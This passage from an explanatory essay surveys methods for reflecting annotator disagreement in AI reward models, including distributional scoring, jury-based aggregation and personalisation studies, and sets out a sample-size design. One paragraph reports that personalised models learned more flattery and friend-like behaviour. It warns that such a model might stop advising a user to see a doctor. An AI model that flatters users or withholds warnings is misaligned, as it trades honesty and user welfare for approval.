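Siththaranjan and colleagues propose *distributional preference learning*, in which the reward model predicts a range of scores for each answer instead of a single number. In the simpler version, each answer has an average score μ and a spread σ, and

P(A preferred to B) = Φ((μ_A − μ_B) / √(σ_A² + σ_B²))

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which turns the result into a probability. A large spread means that people, or the standards they applied, probably disagree about the answer.

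A developer can then avoid divisive answers by ranking each one by a low point in its range of scores, such as the score it would exceed 99% of the time. Suppose the cautious headache answer has an average of 1.0 and a spread of 2.0, and the direct one has an average of 0.8 and a spread of 0.5. The cautious answer's low point is −3.7 and the direct answer's is −0.4, so the direct answer ranks higher despite its lower average.

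The researchers tested this on their mixed helpfulness and harmlessness labels. The ordinary reward model scored the harmful answer higher on 25.1% of jailbreak prompts. Ranking by the low point cut that share to 20.3% with the simpler version and 13.4% with a more flexible one, while accuracy on helpfulness fell by about two percentage points. When the same models ranked answers by their averages, they did worse than the ordinary model (30.5% and 32.1%), so the improvement came from the ranking rule.

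That rule would suit medicine better than fiction. A story that some readers love and others hate would lose to a bland one that nobody minds. Even in medicine, it could let a few people with extreme views veto an answer that nearly everyone else needs.

The method is easy to apply because it needs no information about annotators, but this is also its main weakness. If doctors label all the medical prompts and lawyers all the legal ones, the labels within each domain can look consistent. The model would then predict a narrow range in both, and the developer would see no sign that different groups of annotators had set the priorities.

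*MiCRo* (Shen, Yao and colleagues, 2025) proves that if annotators belong to groups with different preferences, a single Bradley-Terry model has an error that no amount of data can remove. The paper instead trains several reward models together and weights them according to the prompt. But if each kind of task has a separate pool of annotators, these weights can't show whether a difference came from the people or the task, a limitation shared by Wang and colleagues' gate. The paper also tests the method's ability to separate qualities more rigorously than its ability to separate people, because two of the three training datasets were built from ratings of the same answers on different qualities.

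### Choosing a jury

*Jury Learning* (Gordon, Patel and colleagues, 2022) lets a developer decide explicitly whose judgments count. The system learns to predict how each annotator would rate a new text. The developer specifies the make-up of a 12-person jury, for example six women and six men, and the system draws annotators who fit. It averages their predicted ratings, repeats this with many juries of the same make-up, and reports the median result.

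The jury system was trained on 107,620 online comments, each rated for toxicity from 0 to 4 by five of 17,280 annotators. A standard model's predictions of individual ratings were off by 0.90 points on average. A version of the jury system that used only each annotator's group memberships was off by 0.81, and the full version, which also used the annotator's individual ID, was off by 0.61. More than two-thirds of the improvement came from identifying the individual. The gain was especially large for Black annotators' ratings, where the average error fell from 1.12 to 0.65.

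Sixteen moderators of online communities designed juries that had 2.9 times as many non-White members as the original annotator pool and changed the verdict on 14% of comments. A jury's composition therefore matters, but the moderators now decide whose views count, and somebody has to justify their choices. The jurors' votes are also predictions of how people who never saw the comment would judge it. These predictions may be good evidence of what those people would think, but they give the verdict little of the authority of a real vote.

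The developer can also change the jury to suit the text. Gordon and colleagues suggest adding women when a comment concerns women, and a medical developer could similarly add uninsured patients when a question involves paying for care. The developer would then be setting priorities for each context deliberately. This would need far more annotators than medical projects usually have. HealthBench's 262 doctors, for example, could not fill many seats for rural doctors from one country. Gordon and colleagues also have not tested juries on long AI answers, which are harder to judge than short comments.

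Another approach aims to use less data about each group. In *Group Preference Optimization*, Zhao, Dang and Grover (2023) trained a small add-on model on the survey answers of many groups to predict a new group's opinions from about 15 to 20 examples. It matched the opinions of 22 American demographic groups 7.1% better than the next-best method, and those of 14 countries 8.4% better.

Each of the fifteen examples combines the answers of everyone in the group who took the survey, so the method reduces the number of questions a developer must ask, but not the number of people. Zhao and colleagues tested it only on multiple-choice questions in English, and they warn that it can reproduce a group's harmful preferences as faithfully as its harmless ones.

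### What personalising achieved with real people

Personalising avoids the need for one answer that suits everybody. Kirk, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *PRISM-X*, tested it by inviting back 530 participants from 52 countries, two years after they had rated answers for PRISM. Each person talked to four versions of Meta's Llama without knowing which was which:

- the standard model;
- a model fine-tuned on everyone's PRISM preferences together;
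- a model fine-tuned on the same data that also learned a short code for each person's tastes;
- a model whose prompt described the participant.

The table shows how the three adapted models did against the standard one.

| Model | Chosen as best first answer | Rating compared with the standard model (0–100 scale) |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 22.0% | – |
| Everyone's preferences | 28.5% | +4.33 |
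| Personal code | 31.8% | +5.78 |
| Description in the prompt | 17.7% | −3.61 |

About three-quarters of the benefit came from training on a varied group of people. The personal code added only 1.46 points and made no significant difference to how participants ranked the models after a full conversation. Kirk and colleagues suggest that if people asked about the same topics as before, the model trained on everyone's preferences may already have linked those topics to their tastes, which would help explain the small gap.

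The model given a description of the user did worse than one given no information about them, largely because its answers were shorter. The researchers used fairly small models and simple prompts, so better models and prompts might do well. Still, the result is a reason not to assume that a few facts about a person reveal what they want to read.

A more serious objection to giving people whatever they rate highly is that participants rewarded flattery and friend-like behaviour. The fine-tuned models did more of both, by about half a point each on ten-point scales. In medicine, a model that learned one man's tastes might stop telling him to see a doctor because he dislikes hearing it. Personalising is therefore safer for tone and detail than for warnings. It also helps only users who have given feedback, which may exclude people who rarely use AI.

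Participants preferred methods that asked for their views directly, rating them 74.2 out of 100 for acceptability, compared with 52.5 for methods that inferred preferences from things like demographics or chat history. Asking is not especially expensive. Paying all 530 people £12 an hour for sessions that averaged 52 minutes cost about £5,500, excluding recruitment fees and the cost of training the models.

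Simulating the participants would have been cheaper but much less accurate. Even when given a person's real conversations, GPT-4o picked that person's favourite model only 40.1% of the time, compared with 25% for random guessing. The participants' own ratings matched their rankings 68.8% of the time.

### A crossed design

Before choosing a remedy, a developer should find out whether its pools of annotators disagree. A *crossed* design, in which every pool judges every domain, can test this. For example, the pools might be doctors and members of the public, and the domains medicine, law and fiction. For each domain, the developer prepares 100 pairs of answers. Each pair has one cautious and one direct answer (or, in fiction, one conventional and one daring) of similar length. Professionals check the medical and legal pairs for accuracy. Each annotator then judges 20 pairs from each domain,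 under the same instructions.

If doctors are more cautious than the public by the same margin in every subject, the likely cause is who the annotators are. If both groups are more cautious in medicine than in law, the likely cause is the task. If doctors are more cautious than the public only in medicine, that would suggest their caution comes from medical experience and doesn't extend to other subjects.

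The number of labels needed depends on how often people disagree about the same pair. In *Expert Evaluation of Clinical AI Tools on Real Point-of-Care Clinical Queries* (2026), 149 American doctors compared answers from medical AI systems, and two doctors who judged the same comparison agreed 74.1% to 76.9% of the time. The assumed disagreement rate here is 25% for both pools in medicine and law. For fiction it is 45%, the rate among general readers in Chakrabarty and colleagues' study.

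To have an 80% chance of detecting a gap of ten percentage points between the pools, at the usual 5% threshold, each pool needs

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × disagreement rate / gap²

independent labels per domain. In medicine, that is 7.84 × 0.25 / 0.01, or 196. Labels from the same person are not independent, though. If 10% of the remaining variation comes from each person's general lean within a domain, 20 labels per person raise the requirement by a factor of 1 + 19 × 0.1, or 2.9.

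| Aim | Independent labels per pool in each domain | People per pool |
|---|---|---|
| Detect a ten-point gap in medicine, or in law | 196 | 29 |
| Detect a ten-point gap in fiction | 353 | 52 |
| Detect that the gap in medicine differs from the gap in fiction by ten points | 549 | 80 |

The last aim matters most for context-specific priorities, because it is to test whether the pool's influence changes with the task. This requires 160 people giving 60 labels each, or 9,600 in total. Repeating six pairs for each person to measure inconsistency raises the total to 10,560.

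At two minutes per judgment, about the pace of JudgmentBench's lawyers, each pool would work for 176 hours. Paying the doctors $125 an hour and the public $15 would cost about $25,000, plus the cost of preparing the pairs. A large developer could afford that, but the estimate depends heavily on its assumptions. If individual leanings account for 20% of the remaining variation instead of 10%, each pool would need 132 people. If the gap varies a lot between pairs, each domain would also need more than 100 pairs.

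### Small groups and quotas

A study large enough to compare doctors with the public can still be too small to show what a minority group wants. If eight of the 80 members of the public are Black, the average for those eight in medicine will be uncertain by about nine percentage points either way. A model trained on their labels would partly learn their personal habits. Detecting a ten-point gap between Black and White patients in medicine would take about 29 people from each group, so the developer would have to recruit more Black participants than a representative sample contains.

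Combinations of characteristics soon become too rare for this. Even among the 11,262 annotators in Gordon and colleagues' test data, only 54 were conservative Hispanic men. Their system can fill gaps by drawing on similar annotators, but they warn that relying on this too much can erase the views that make a small group distinctive.

Quotas also risk stereotyping. Reserving a seat for a Black patient can suggest that Black people share one opinion, yet the Black Americans Basoah and colleagues interviewed disagreed about whether AI should write in African American English at all. Gordon and colleagues try to prevent such stereotyping by predicting individuals' judgments and showing where each juror falls within the range of their group. A developer can do something similar by using quotas to decide whom to ask, then treating each label as one person's view.

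Developers would often do better to recruit annotators for circumstances relevant to the question. For advice about seeing a doctor, these include having no insurance, living far from a hospital and writing in a second language. Demographics still matter when some groups are more likely to be harmed, as when doctors attribute a woman's chest pain to anxiety. For answers about chest pain, developers should recruit enough women to find out whether they judge the answers differently, without assuming that they will.
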